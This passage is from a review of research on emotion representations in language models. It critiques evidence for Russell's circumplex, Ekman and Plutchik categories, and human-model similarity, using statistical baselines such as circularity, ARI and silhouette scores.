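Shuffling the names of the 17 emotions on the same map would give an average R² of 1/16, or about .06, so a map that doesn't represent arousal would easily pass this test.

To find axes that stand out from the rest, Choi and Weber divided each eigenvalue (the variance along one axis of the map) by the next one and compared the ratios with those from shuffled distances. In 16 of Gemma's 42 layers, the first eigenvalue was significantly larger than the second. If the emotions formed a ring, the first two would be about equal and the third much smaller. The result fits one prominent axis, presumably valence, and many smaller ones.

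### Could the method have bent the map?

Using accuracy as a distance can produce a V even when the model doesn't represent arousal. Suppose the emotions lie on a line, with neutral halfway between joy and sadness. Classifiers separate joy from neutral and sadness from neutral with an accuracy of .8 each, and joy from sadness with an accuracy of .95. For the three points to stay on a line, the distance from joy to sadness would have to be 1.6, but accuracy can't exceed 1, so the points form a V with neutral at the vertex.

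This bending happens for almost any realistic accuracies, since even a useless classifier scores about .5. With 20 emotions, the bending could be spread over many dimensions, but MDS tends to draw a line as an arch when short distances are accurate and long ones are capped.

Isomap is meant to reveal the true shape by measuring distances through neighboring emotions, so it can unroll a V into a line from unpleasant through neutral to pleasant. In one dimension, its median advantage was .161 in Gemma and .127 in Mistral, on a score from 0 to 1 for how well a map preserves neighbors. Choi and Weber suggest that this advantage came from unrolling the V. That may be right, but adding up short distances would also undo a bend caused by the accuracy ceiling, so we can't use the improvement to tell a V from such a bend.

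The same problem applies to their comparison with human brains. They used EEG recordings from 123 people watching 28 emotional clips, trained classifiers for pairs of emotions, and again found a V with neutral at the corner. Both analyses turned classifier accuracies into distances, which could have bent a straight line into a V.

Their check with cosine distance avoids this problem. The maps still grouped similar emotions and aligned with ANEW across all layers, but Choi and Weber don't say whether the V remained. Measuring the bend in those maps would be a simple way to find out.

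The V could still be real, since some human word ratings have a weak one. In Gemma 2 27B, where no classifiers were involved, Hollowell found a correlation of .24 between an emotion's distance from the middle of the valence component and its position on PC2, or about 6% of the variance. A strict V would also have no emotions that are both pleasant and calm, but Gemma places "serene" near the low end of PC2. All four quadrants contain emotions: "outraged" and "nervous" in one, "playful" and "excited" in another, "loving" and "hopeful" in the third, and "depressed" and "sullen" in the last. So when the list includes calm emotions, the model's map looks more like a filled plane with a slight bend than a V.

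### How round is the circle?

Sun and colleagues report a circle in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. They projected the 27 emotion vectors onto their fitted valence and arousal axes, fitted a circle to the points, and calculated

circularity = mean distance from the center / standard deviation of the distances.

A perfect ring has infinite circularity because all its points are the same distance from the centre. Sun and colleagues report values of 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. They give no baseline, but some are easy to calculate. In a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 on each axis, distances from the centre have a mean of √(π/2) and a standard deviation of √(2 − π/2), so the circularity is about 1.91. For points spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, the distances have a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of √(1/18), so the circularity is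 about 2.83.

| Arrangement | Circularity |
|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 1.91 |
| Filled square | 2.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.76 |
| Filled disc | 2.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.13 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.08 |
| Llama's own ratings of the 27 labels | 5.7 |
| Outline of an ellipse with twice the variance on one axis | 8.3 |
| Two tight clumps on opposite sides of the center | Very large |

Qwen3-14B scores slightly below a filled disc. Qwen3-8B scores slightly above one, but 27 points from a disc could easily score 3 when the center is fitted to them. Only Llama scores clearly higher than a disc, and even its distances from the center vary by about 25% of the average radius. An elliptical ring stretched to match the variances of Gemma's first two components would score about twice as high.

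A high circularity score doesn't establish a ring either, because the score doesn't depend on where around the circle the points fall. Two tight clumps, one of pleasant emotions and one of unpleasant ones, would also score high, because every point would be about the same distance from the center. This could plausibly happen, since most emotion words are either clearly pleasant or clearly unpleasant.

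Llama's result also has a simpler explanation. Sun and colleagues fitted the two axes to Llama's own ratings of the 27 labels, and the fitted positions match those ratings closely, so they necessarily reproduce much of the ratings' shape. The published ratings have a circularity of about 5.7 measured from the center of a fitted circle, and 3.8 measured from their average. With enough components and no penalty, the regression could have produced the same shape from random vectors.

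Once the fit between the ratings and the vectors is good, the circle tells us almost nothing more. Sun and colleagues correctly point out that their method doesn't strictly guarantee a circle, because the ratings describe labels while the vectors come from Reddit comments. A poor fit would have shown that the two don't match.

The ratings cover only part of a circle. With zero on both scales as the center, they run from relief at 0° through excitement and anger to sadness at 217°. The remaining 143° is empty, in the calm half of the ring where Russell had "sleepy" and "calm". An arc can still score 5.7 because the measure doesn't penalize gaps.

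### Tests of order and spacing

A ring also requires the emotions to come in the right order. Belaref, Sadok and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Decoding of Russell's Circumplex Model of Affect*, tested this, though in text and speech encoders rather than chat models. They averaged the vectors for each of Russell's eight categories, such as excited, contented and depressed, and reduced them to ten principal components. With "aroused" fixed, the other seven categories have 7! = 5,040 possible orders. For each order, they added the cosine similarities between neighbors, including the last and first categories. The order with the highest total is the smoothest path around the categories.

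When the researchers combined text and speech, the smoothest path matched Russell's order exactly. A random order would match, in either direction, only once in 2,520 tries. But they had trained the combined model to classify emotions. They had also sorted the podcast clips into Russell's categories by human ratings of valence and arousal, so "excited" meant a clip near 45° on the plane. A model that tracked the two ratings even roughly would put the categories in order. The test is still useful, and it would be easy to apply to emotion vectors from a model without emotion training. But it can't establish a ring without other tests, because points around the edge of a lopsided shape can also be in the right order.

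*Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) compares how models arrange 12 emotions with an evenly spaced ring, by correlating the distances between emotions in the model with those on the ring. Before any emotion training, the correlation was .57 for mE5 and .52 for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, two models built to produce text embeddings, and .22 for Llama-3.2-3B.

These moderate scores are not clear evidence of a ring, because the target distances depend heavily on valence. The target distance between two emotions is one unit for each step around the ring, plus four units if one is positive and the other negative. If six neighboring emotions are positive and the other six negative, a model that distinguishes only positive from negative emotions would correlate at about .90 with the target. A score of .57 could therefore come entirely from valence.

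Yamauchi and Aizawa also trained models to arrange emotions in a ring, by rewarding similarities that matched the cosine of the angle between two emotions. The score rose to about .76 in mE5, and a plot of the first two components showed a clear circle. But the emotions were harder to tell apart than after training that only pushed them apart. On a measure of how well clusters matched the emotion labels, mE5 scored .72 with the ring training and .76 with the other, while Llama scored .58 and .73.

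Twelve emotions evenly spaced on a ring are only 30° from their neighbors, whereas in a space with thousands of dimensions all twelve can be 90° apart. Ordinary training doesn't obviously require a model to keep its emotion vectors in a plane, and spreading them across more dimensions may make similar emotions, such as guilt and shame, easier to distinguish. Even in Gemma 2 27B, the first two principal components account for only 40% of the variance among the emotion vectors.

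### What would a proper test look like?

A convincing test would check several things on the same set of vectors:

- The emotions are about equally far from the center, with few in the middle.
- They are spread around the whole circle, without large gaps.
- Their order matches the order in human data.
- The result beats a suitable null, such as random points with the same variance on each axis. If the researcher fitted the axes to ratings, the null should also shuffle the ratings and refit the axes every time.

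None of the studies above combines these checks. Sun and colleagues measured distance from the center but didn't compare it with a null. Belaref and colleagues tested order, and Yamauchi and Aizawa tested order and spacing together, without separating them from valence. Choi and Weber used a null to test agreement with human ratings, which can occur without a ring. Sofroniew and colleagues say only that Claude's axes "coarsely" reproduce the circumplex, a fair description given that their evidence is two correlations and a plot.

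Hollowell's released vectors would allow a full test on Gemma, whose first two components don't rule out a ring. PC1 has twice the variance of PC2, so a ring would appear as an ellipse about 1.4 times as long as it is wide. The 171 words include many for fear and low mood but few for sleepiness or fatigue, so plotting all of them would leave the bottom of the ring sparse however Gemma represents emotions. A better test would use human ratings to pick perhaps 30 words spread evenly around the circle, including some with mild valence and arousal. If those mild words fell in the middle of Gemma's map, the shape would be a disc, which is what Russell conceded for people.

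## Do emotions cluster into the categories of Ekman or Plutchik?

Emotions in language models cluster only partly into the categories of Ekman or Plutchik. The models place similar emotions close together, and joy, anger and fear each have a recognizable group of related emotions around them. But disgust has no group of its own, and Plutchik's wheel places fear opposite anger, while the models do not. Discrete categories would also have gaps between the groups, which no study so far has demonstrated.

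### Decodable, adjacent or separate?

When researchers report that emotions "cluster" in a model, they may mean any of three things:

- Categories are decodable, so a classifier can distinguish texts about fear from texts about anger.
- Similar emotions are neighbors, so "afraid" is closer to "scared" than to "bored".
- There are gaps, so few words or texts fall between fear and anger.

Only gaps between groups of emotion representations would favor Ekman's six categories over a continuum, because similar emotions would also be neighbors on an unbroken ring, and a classifier can learn to divide such a ring into six arcs.

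A classifier can distinguish two emotions quite accurately even when there is no gap between them. Suppose texts about fear and texts about anger form equal bell curves along one direction, with averages two standard deviations apart. A cutoff halfway between the averages classifies 84% of the texts correctly, but the combined distribution still has a single peak, at the cutoff. At 90% accuracy, the distribution has two peaks, but it is only about 15% lower midway between them. Choi and Weber's pairwise classifiers were slightly more than 90% accurate in Gemma-2-9B, but their sample left out many in-between comments.

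The evidence that similar emotions have similar vectors is very strong. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found cosine similarities of .987 for "afraid" and "scared", .977 for "joyful" and "happy", and .965 for "compassionate" and "empathetic". *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) reports .94 to .97 for similar pairs in another model. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compared six Gemma 2 models. A linear map from one model to another, fitted on some emotions, placed the remaining emotions nearest to their own vectors in the second model.

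### The ten clusters in Claude and Gemma

Sofroniew and colleagues grouped Claude's 171 emotion vectors with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centers, assigns each emotion to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It tries to minimize

Σ ‖v(e) − c(e)‖²,

where c(e) is the center of the group that contains emotion e.

K-means returns k groups whatever the data look like. If the data form an unbroken ring and k = 10, it divides the ring into ten arcs of about 36° each. Sofroniew and colleagues tried several values of k and reported the results for ten, so they chose the number of clusters rather than discovering it. They had Claude name the clusters.

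Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma with k = 10. The table shows which Gemma clusters contain the members of each Claude cluster, with cluster sizes in parentheses.

| Claude's cluster | Where Gemma's clusters put the same emotions |
|---|---|
| Exuberant Joy (20) | All in Exuberant Joy (24) |
| Peaceful Contentment (9) | All in Hopeful Serenity (16) |
| Compassionate Gratitude (15) | 7 in Compassionate Warmth (8), 7 in Hopeful Serenity, 1 in Low Mood and Depletion (32) |
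| Competitive Pride (9) | 6 in Contemptuous Vigilance (15), 2 in Exuberant Joy, 1 in Compassionate Warmth |
| Playful Amusement (2) | Both in Exuberant Joy |
| Depleted Disengagement (15) | 10 in Low Mood and Depletion, 4 in Weary Lethargy (4), 1 in Fear and Overwhelm |
| Vigilant Suspicion (3) | 2 in Contemptuous Vigilance, 1 in Fear and Overwhelm |
| Hostile Anger (25) | 17 in Hostile Anger (17), 7 in Contemptuous Vigilance, 1 in Guilt and Self-Reproach (14) |
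| Fear and Overwhelm (41) | 27 in Fear and Overwhelm (29), 11 in Stunned Astonishment (12), 3 in Guilt and Self-Reproach |
| Despair and Shame (32) | 21 in Low Mood and Depletion, 10 in Guilt and Self-Reproach, 1 in Stunned Astonishment |

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well two groupings agree by looking at pairs:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E).

T is the number of pairs that both groupings place in the same group, M is the average of the two groupings' totals of such pairs, and E is the value of T expected by chance. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Claude's clusters place 2,092 pairs of emotions in the same group and Gemma's place 1,730, so M is 1,911. They have 1,158 of these pairs in common (T), compared with 249 expected by chance (E), which gives an ARI of .547.

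### How stable are the clusters?

K-means can give different answers from different random starts. Hollowell ran it 50 times on the same Gemma vectors, and the average agreement between runs was .686, with a minimum of .467. The average agreement with Claude's clusters across those runs was .660, so the published run's .547 is somewhat low. Because Gemma's clusters match Claude's almost as well as they match those from other Gemma runs, most of the apparent disagreement between the two models could come from the algorithm.

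Is .686 high enough to suggest real gaps? One way to judge is to calculate the agreement for a ring with no gaps. Cut an evenly filled ring into ten equal arcs, then shift all the cuts by a fraction f of an arc. For a large number of points, the two groupings agree at

ARI = [f² + (1 − f)² − .1] / .9.

If the shift is random, this averages .63 and never falls below .44. Gemma's figures are only slightly higher, so an ARI of .686 isn't evidence of gaps. The comparison doesn't rule out gaps either, because Gemma's emotions don't lie on a simple ring, and a smooth cloud with more dimensions might well give less stable clusters.

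The joy, anger and fear families match best between Gemma and Claude. Hollowell compared each Gemma family with its closest match in Claude by dividing the number of emotions they share by the number that appear in either. The scores were .83 for joy, .68 for anger and .63 for fear. The emotions that moved most between runs were "infatuated", "paranoid", "mortified", "embarrassed", "restless" and "bored". "Infatuated" has one fairly strong tie, to "aroused" (.548), and its other ties are weak and spread across several families.

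Hollowell also calculated what share of each emotion's ten nearest neighbors belonged to its own cluster. The average was .95 for anger and .89 for fear. On an evenly filled ring, arcs with as many members as these two clusters would score about .82 and .90, so anger is noticeably more compact than an arc, but fear is not. The lowest score, .28 for Weary Lethargy, is misleading because the cluster has only four members. Each can have at most three of its ten nearest neighbors in the cluster, so the maximum score is .30. Stunned Astonishment has twelve members and could reach 1.0, but it scores only .45, so it is a loose cluster.

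Hollowell interprets the emotions as forming a graded structure with tight cores, which seems right. But we can't learn much from these results about the space between the cores, because each emotion vector is an average over 1,200 stories. Fear and anger would be two separate points even if the individual stories blended smoothly from one emotion into the other.

### Comparing the clusters with Ekman's six and Plutchik's eight

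Plutchik's eight primary emotions include all six of Ekman's, if we treat joy and happiness as the same, plus trust and anticipation.

| Category | Closest cluster in Claude | Closest cluster in Gemma | Does it have its own family? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Exuberant Joy | Exuberant Joy | Yes |
| Anger | Hostile Anger | Hostile Anger | Yes |
| Fear | Fear and Overwhelm | Fear and Overwhelm | Yes, but a broad one |
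| Sadness | Despair and Shame | Low Mood and Depletion | Partly |
| Surprise | Fear and Overwhelm | Stunned Astonishment | Only in Gemma |
| Disgust | Fear and Overwhelm | Fear and Overwhelm | No |
| Trust | No clear match on the word list | No clear match on the word list | Untested |
| Anticipation | "Eager" in Exuberant Joy, "vigilant" in Vigilant Suspicion | "Eager" in Exuberant Joy, "vigilant" in Contemptuous Vigilance | No |

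In both models, sadness shares a cluster with other emotions. Claude's cluster also contains guilt, shame and jealousy, while Gemma's contains boredom and laziness. Ekman has only one clearly pleasant category, but both models divide pleasant emotions among several clusters, with contentment and compassion separate from joy.

The list includes many words related to surprise, such as "amazed", "astonished" and "dumbstruck", which could plausibly have formed their own cluster, but in Claude they were all in the fear cluster. Disgust was very unlikely to form a cluster, because "disgusted" is the only word for it on the list and k-means rarely gives a single item its own cluster. The closest alternatives, "contemptuous", "disdainful" and "scornful", were grouped with anger in Claude and with suspicion and spite in Gemma. Adding words such as "revolted", "nauseated" and "repulsed" would make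 the test fairer.

Plutchik also predicts that mild and strong forms of an emotion belong together. *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association* (2026) lists these forms, and several have close equivalents among the 171 emotions. "Annoyed", "angry" and "enraged" share a cluster in both models, as do "sad" and "grief-stricken". Plutchik treats serenity as mild joy and boredom as mild disgust, but "serene" and "joyful" are in different clusters in both models, as are "bored" and "disgusted".

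The wheel's opposites do worse:

- Joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity in Claude, as Plutchik predicts. So would any theory with a valence axis.
- Fear and anger both fall on the unpleasant side of Claude's first principal component. Exact opposites would fall on different sides.
- Trust and disgust are untestable with this list, because it has no word for trust.
- Surprise and anticipation are hard to test, because the list has no direct word for anticipation.

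Even clearly opposed emotions may not point in exactly opposite directions. In *The Psychology of an AI Hacker*, "optimistic" and "upset" have a cosine similarity of −.83, or an angle of about 146°.

### Probing for Ekman's categories

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tested Ekman's categories on about 400,000 texts in the style of Reddit comments. Some were real comments, some were neutral comments that a Qwen3 model had rewritten to add an emotion, and the rest were synthetic. The same model labeled each text as neutral or as one of Ekman's six emotions. Zhang and Zhong then trained probes (small two-layer networks) to predict the label from a model's activation at the last token.

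Random guessing among seven equally common labels would be right 14% of the time. Probes on the final layer reached 72% accuracy in Qwen3-0.6B, 81% in Qwen3-8B and 77% in LLaMA 3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 64% a quarter of the way through the layers to 80% at three quarters. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that emotion labels are easiest to decode around the middle layers.

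Zhang and Zhong's plots show tight, well-separated clusters in the larger models, which they interpret as a clear internal geometry of emotion. But they plotted the probe's seven output probabilities, not the activations. The probe is trained to give one label a probability near 1 and the others near 0, so an accurate probe places texts near seven separate corners even if the activations form a continuum. The contours also omit sparser regions, where many texts between the clusters would be. The tighter clusters in larger models may mean only that the probe is more accurate.

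The overlaps in these plots are more informative, because they appear despite the training. Anger and disgust were nearly inseparable in all four models plotted. In the story-based studies, by contrast, "disgusted" was in the fear cluster. The texts may explain this difference. Disgust on Reddit is often directed at people, which brings it close to anger, whereas the story prompt asked for physical sensations, which disgust may share with fear.

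### Clusters or a continuum?

In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) come closest to testing for gaps between emotion categories. They asked seven models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters to identify the emotion in 36,308 GoEmotions comments, then clustered the activations at the last token of the prompt. Because they clustered individual comments instead of averages, texts that fall between two emotions could be evidence against distinct categories.

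They ran k-means with 2 to 35 clusters and scored each result by its silhouette. For a single text, this is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other texts in its cluster and b is the average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means that the text is well inside a separate cluster, and a score near 0 means that it is on a boundary.

The average silhouette was highest with two clusters in every model. These mostly divided pleasant from unpleasant emotions, with a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%. If Ekman's categories were the main structure, we would expect the silhouette to peak near six or seven clusters. This result doesn't completely rule out such categories, since moderately tight categories could still give a peak at two if the gap between pleasant and unpleasant emotions were large.

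It isn't evidence of a gap between pleasant and unpleasant emotions either, because points spread evenly along a line have an average silhouette of about .63 when split into two halves.

Iyer and colleagues also compared the clusters with the human labels using adjusted mutual information, which, like the ARI, is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. With 28 clusters, agreement with the 28 labels peaked at .17 to .21, depending on the model. With the labels grouped into six Ekman-style families plus neutral, three to six clusters were enough to reach 95% of the best agreement. So the comments don't naturally divide into seven groups that match the seven categories.

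The families still have some influence on the clusters:

| Two comments with | Chance of sharing one of 28 clusters |
|---|---|
| The same emotion label | 14.0–17.6% |
| Different labels from the same family | 5.0–6.0% |
| Labels from different families | 2.7–3.1% |

The family effect appeared in all seven models and was statistically significant (p = .0001). The pair of fear and nervousness was always among the three most strongly connected pairs of labels. Consistent with Zhang and Zhong, anger and disgust also shared clusters more often than expected, although they belong to different Ekman families.

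These results fit a continuum with some bunching better than they fit separate categories. However, human raters also confuse neighboring GoEmotions labels, so some of the overlap comes from the labels. The data are also uneven (12,823 comments are labeled neutral and only 39 grief), and k-means gives common categories more influence.

Clusters may also reflect the type of text rather than its emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compared texts full of emotional keywords with clinical texts that had none. In four of six models, the activations clustered more by type of text than by emotion. Even in the instruction-tuned Llama-8B, where emotion mattered more, the silhouette score for emotion was only .091.

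A stronger test would use texts not selected as clear examples of one emotion, such as diary entries, along with deliberate blends of neighboring emotions. For each pair of emotions, such as fear and anger, the researcher would place the texts along the line between the two emotions' average activations and look for a dip in the number of texts near the middle. The researcher would then compare the result with a smooth cloud of points that has the same overall spread as the real activations in every direction but no gaps. If the real activations had deeper dips than the cloud, and the same dips appeared in a fresh set of texts, that would be good evidence for discrete categories. Stories written to order can't provide this evidence, because a gap could appear just because the writer never produced the in-between cases.

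Models' answers look more categorical than their activations. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared how people and language models describe emotions in terms of appraisals. A classifier predicting the emotion from the appraisals scored .26 for people and .63 to .80 for models, where 1 is perfect. Part of this difference may be that people in a group have different lives and opinions, while repeated answers from one model are likely to be similar. Categories can also emerge from models' similarity judgments, but these are also answers rather than activations.

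### A tree from output probabilities

Even if emotions have no clean categories at one level, they could still form a hierarchy, with specific emotions inside broader ones. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a hierarchy in language models' predictions. Its "emotion wheel" is Shaver's 1987 hierarchy drawn as a circle, not Plutchik's wheel.

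They had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences expressing varied emotions, and after each one they added "The emotion in this sentence is". They then recorded the probability that a model gave to each of Shaver's 135 emotion words as the next word. If Y(n, a) is the probability of word a after sentence n, then

C(a, b) = Σ Y(n, a) Y(n, b), summed over the sentences,

is large when a and b are likely after the same sentences. Dividing by a's total gives an estimate of how likely b is when a applies:

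P(b | a) ≈ C(a, b) / Σ C(a, i), summed over all words i.

Word b becomes the parent of word a if P(b | a) exceeds both a chosen threshold and P(a | b). For example, "joy" becomes the parent of "optimism" because "joy" is likely wherever "optimism" is, but "optimism" is less likely wherever "joy" is.

Under the second condition, the parent is always the word with the larger total, because P(b | a) and P(a | b) have the same numerator, C(a, b), and differ only in which word's total they divide by. The word with the larger total is roughly the one the model uses more. Broad terms are often more common than specific ones, but a more common word isn't necessarily a broader category.

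GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree, while Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters produced increasingly deep ones. Okawa and colleagues compared these trees with the human wheel by checking whether words in different branches were also farther apart on the wheel. The correlations were .38, .64 and .51 respectively, so the largest model had the deepest tree but matched the wheel less closely than the 70-billion model did. The method also produced a sensible hierarchy of wine aromas, which suggests that it detects how vocabularies in general are organized.

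Llama 405B's mistakes are better evidence for Shaver's families. When it had to name the emotion in a scenario, it chose the intended one of 135 words only 15.2% of the time, but its answer was in the right one of six families 87.1% of the time. Guessing families in proportion to their size would be right about 21% of the time.

A tree in a model's predictions doesn't show that its activations form a tree. The probabilities measure how likely each emotion word is to complete one particular sentence, and two words can both be likely because people use them interchangeably. Okawa and colleagues also clustered the models' internal representations of the 135 emotions. Larger models again had deeper hierarchies, but the groupings diverged from the psychological ones. The researchers present this divergence as an advantage of their method, but it also means that the human-like tree in a model's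 predictions is a poor guide to how its activations are arranged.

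## Do models judge emotions to be similar where people do?

Models largely agree with people about which English emotion words are similar. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rate how similar two emotions are, their ratings correlate above .9 with those of English speakers. Agreement is lower with Korean speakers, and lower still for emotional videos. Valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, can produce a high correlation by itself, but none of the studies below reports agreement among pleasant emotions alone or among unpleasant ones alone.

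### Why compare similarities?

Rating 57 emotions for valence and arousal produces 114 numbers, all on axes the researcher chose. If people instead rate how similar the emotions are in each of the 1,596 possible pairs, their ratings can reflect any distinction they make, including ones the researcher never thought of. Raters also don't have to share the researcher's understanding of "arousal".

The odd-one-out task of Du and colleagues, in which a model picks the most different of three videos, goes a step further and does without a rating scale. Suppose their algorithm has so far given a puppy video the coordinates (1.5, 0), a baby video (1.2, 0.1) and a car crash (0, 1.6). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives 1.8 for puppy and baby, 0 for puppy and crash, and 0.16 for baby and crash. The predicted probability that the crash is the odd one out is then

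e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^0 + e^0.16) ≈ .74.

The algorithm fits the coordinates to the choices and also penalizes the sum of the coordinates. The penalty pushes most of them to zero, so each video has only a few sizeable coordinates, and a researcher can often name each coordinate.

The coordinates cannot be negative, so two videos can be unrelated but never opposite. Valence therefore has to split into a pleasant coordinate and an unpleasant one, rather than form a single axis from grief to joy. This happened even when Du and colleagues gave the algorithm human ratings on 14 scales. One coordinate correlated with valence at .84 and another at −.83. The method is good for testing which emotions are close together, but it can't test the opposites in Russell's or Plutchik's models.

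### Emotion words

*Representations of emotion concepts* (Kwon, Wager and Phillips, 2022) collected similarity ratings for pairs of 58 emotion words from 839 English speakers, about 15 ratings per pair. It compared these ratings with two sets of word2vec embeddings, GPT-3 embeddings, and a map built from other people's ratings of the emotions on 14 appraisals. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation* (Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips, 2025) kept 57 of the words, added 369 Korean speakers, and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 rate the same pairs ten times each in both languages.

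| Similarities from | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, two versions | .34, .35 | – |
| GPT-3 embeddings | .74 | – |
| Human appraisal ratings | .79 | – |
| GPT-4o, prompted in English | .91 | .71 |
| Claude 3.5, prompted in English | .93 | .72 |
| GPT-4o, prompted in Korean | .88 | .75 |
| Claude 3.5, prompted in Korean | .88 | .77 |
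| Korean speakers | .72 | – |

Claude's correlation of .93 with the English averages is very strong and leaves little room for a better model. Unless Claude and the averages share errors, it also implies that the averages have a reliability of at least about .86 (.93²).

The researchers conclude that both models mainly reflect the English speakers' map, even when they answer in Korean. That is probably right, but the size of the gap is uncertain because they report no noise ceiling for either group (the best score any model could get, given how much people disagree with one another). Korean speakers rated odd pairs such as envy and relaxedness, or boredom and horror, as moderately similar, which could reflect a real cultural difference or just careless or cautious answers. If the Korean averages had a reliability of .70, no model could exceed about .84, and Claude's .77 would be fairly close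 to the limit. Translation is also a problem, because the 25 translators agreed on a Korean equivalent only 66.5% of the time on average, before bilingual experts settled the rest.

*Asking AI to Draw a "Map of Emotions"* (National Institute for Basic Biology, 2026) describes a smaller study in which people placed words on a grid. Ke Han and Eiji Watanabe had 89 people and GPT-4 arrange six basic emotion words, three at a time, with similar words close together. People and GPT-4 both grouped joy with surprise and put anger, fear, disgust and sadness in a second group, whereas word embeddings put joy with anger. Six words give only 15 distances between pairs. The researchers then had GPT-4 arrange 99 words, which give 4,851, and the words also varied by arousal within the pleasant and unpleasant groups. People did not arrange the 99 words, so there was no human result to compare with GPT-4's.

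All of these correlations ignore scale. If a model placed every pair of emotions twice as far apart as people do, the correlation would still be 1. *Too Categorical to be Human* tested for differences in scale with 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions, which 72 Americans and eight language models rated on 17 appraisals. The main components of the models' ratings were broadly similar to those of people's ratings. But every model placed different emotions further apart than people did, and placed different instances of the same emotion closer together. Models also agreed with one another about a typical case of each emotion more than random groups of people did.

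Leaving the emotion's name out of the prompt reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. Some of the spread in the human averages must be noise, because each average comes from only about four ratings, but the researchers report that the main results hold after controlling for this. A model can therefore rank the similarities between emotions much as people do and still have a narrower concept of each emotion.

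### Videos

Words are a convenient test for a language model because it can learn how similar "guilt" and "shame" are from what people write about them. With videos, it must first work out the emotion. Du and colleagues (preprint 2025; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 4 December 2026) tested models on 2,180 video clips, nearly all of those that Cowen and Keltner used. They gave the clips to Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and human-written captions to Llama 3.1, a text-only model with 70 billion.

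The two models made more than 12 million judgments in all, equal to 0.7% of the number of possible triplets. But both models drew on the same pool of triplets, so only 0.41% of the possible triplets were tested. The pool still covers every possible pair of videos, because the researchers built it by taking each pair and adding three different third videos. On average, each pair appears in about nine triplets.

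The 30 coordinates summarize the models' choices well. For Qwen2-VL, they captured 91.59% of the explainable variance in choices that the algorithm hadn't seen. The researchers estimated how much variance was explainable from the model's own consistency, by giving it each of 2,000 triplets 20 times, so the percentage doesn't measure agreement with people.

The preprint simulated human choices from people's ratings on either 34 emotion categories or 14 scales. In the map built from category ratings, 28 of the 30 dimensions each correlated above .95 with a single category, as we would expect if the algorithm were just recovering the labels people had been given.

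The models' coordinates were more mixed. One Qwen2-VL coordinate correlated at .79 with craving and another at .63 with adoration, but a third combined anxiety, excitement and fear. By the researchers' count, 15 of Llama's coordinates and 13 of Qwen2-VL's blended categories with dimensions. They counted a coordinate as interpretable if it correlated above .1 with any of the 48 human ratings. This is a lenient threshold, since a correlation of .1 accounts for 1% of the variance.

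A stricter test measured how well a video's position on each map predicted its emotion category. The correct category, out of 27, was among the three nearest for 72.4% of videos on Llama's map and 70.1% on Qwen2-VL's, compared with 98.6% on the map from human category ratings. Picking three categories at random would succeed about 11% of the time. Qwen2-VL, which was given the videos, did no better on this test than Llama, which was given text about them.

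The journal version adds about 30,000 valid judgments from 100 volunteers, which the researchers compared with the choices of 17 models, according to *硅基生命？*, a *China Science Daily* news report (Zhao, 2026). The models' maps also correlated significantly with both the 34 category ratings and the 14 dimension ratings, but with more than two million pairs of videos, even a tiny correlation would be statistically significant. The human judgments could cover at most 4% of the pairs, which is too few to build a separate map of all 2,180 videos but enough to check whether models make the same choices as people.

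The preprint's own comparison used 22 models and a set of 66 videos, and showed the results in a chart. Larger models, models that process images, and models with extra training on empathy tended to be closer to the human ratings. The score was

corrected r = r(model, human) / √(reliability of model × reliability of human).

For example, correcting for reliabilities of .90 and .80 would raise a raw correlation of .60 to .71. This correction is sensible when the human data are individual choices. But when a computer derives the choices from average ratings, the human reliability no longer reflects how much people disagree, so a high corrected score isn't evidence that a model has reached the human limit.

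### How well do people agree with each other?

If 60% of people pick video A in a triplet, 30% pick B and 10% pick C, the best possible model always answers A and matches a person's choice 60% of the time, which is the noise ceiling for that triplet. Two randomly chosen people agree only 46% of the time (.6² + .3² + .1²). A model can therefore agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other, without understanding emotion better than they do.

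*Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* provides a usable human ceiling, though it uses ratings instead of similarity judgments. Its first data set covers 550 videos and 80 emotions. The researchers split the four raters for each emotion into two pairs and built a table of video similarities from each half of the data. They compared the two halves with each other, then compared the full human data with data from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

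| Measure | Two groups of people | Gemini and people | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of the ratings for one video | .313 | .374 | About .01 |
| Correlation between tables of similarities | .859 | .558 | About 0 |
| Videos matched to themselves without labels | 16.4% | 2.4% | 1.0–1.2% |
| Videos matched to the right one of ten groups | 66.2% | 50.5% | 17–19% |

The last two rows come from an algorithm that pairs videos across the two maps without using their identities, choosing the pairing that best preserves the distances on both. Gemini's map usually places videos in the right broad region but in the wrong position within it. On the 2,184 usable videos from Cowen and Keltner's set, Gemini's table correlated with the human one at .555, almost the same figure.

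Gemini's ratings are compared with the average of all four raters, whereas each human half has only two raters and is noisier. Gemini's higher score on single videos therefore doesn't show that it knows people's feelings better than other people do. The human ceiling is also inexact because the same person can be in one half for one emotion and in the other half for another, which could raise the agreement between the halves.

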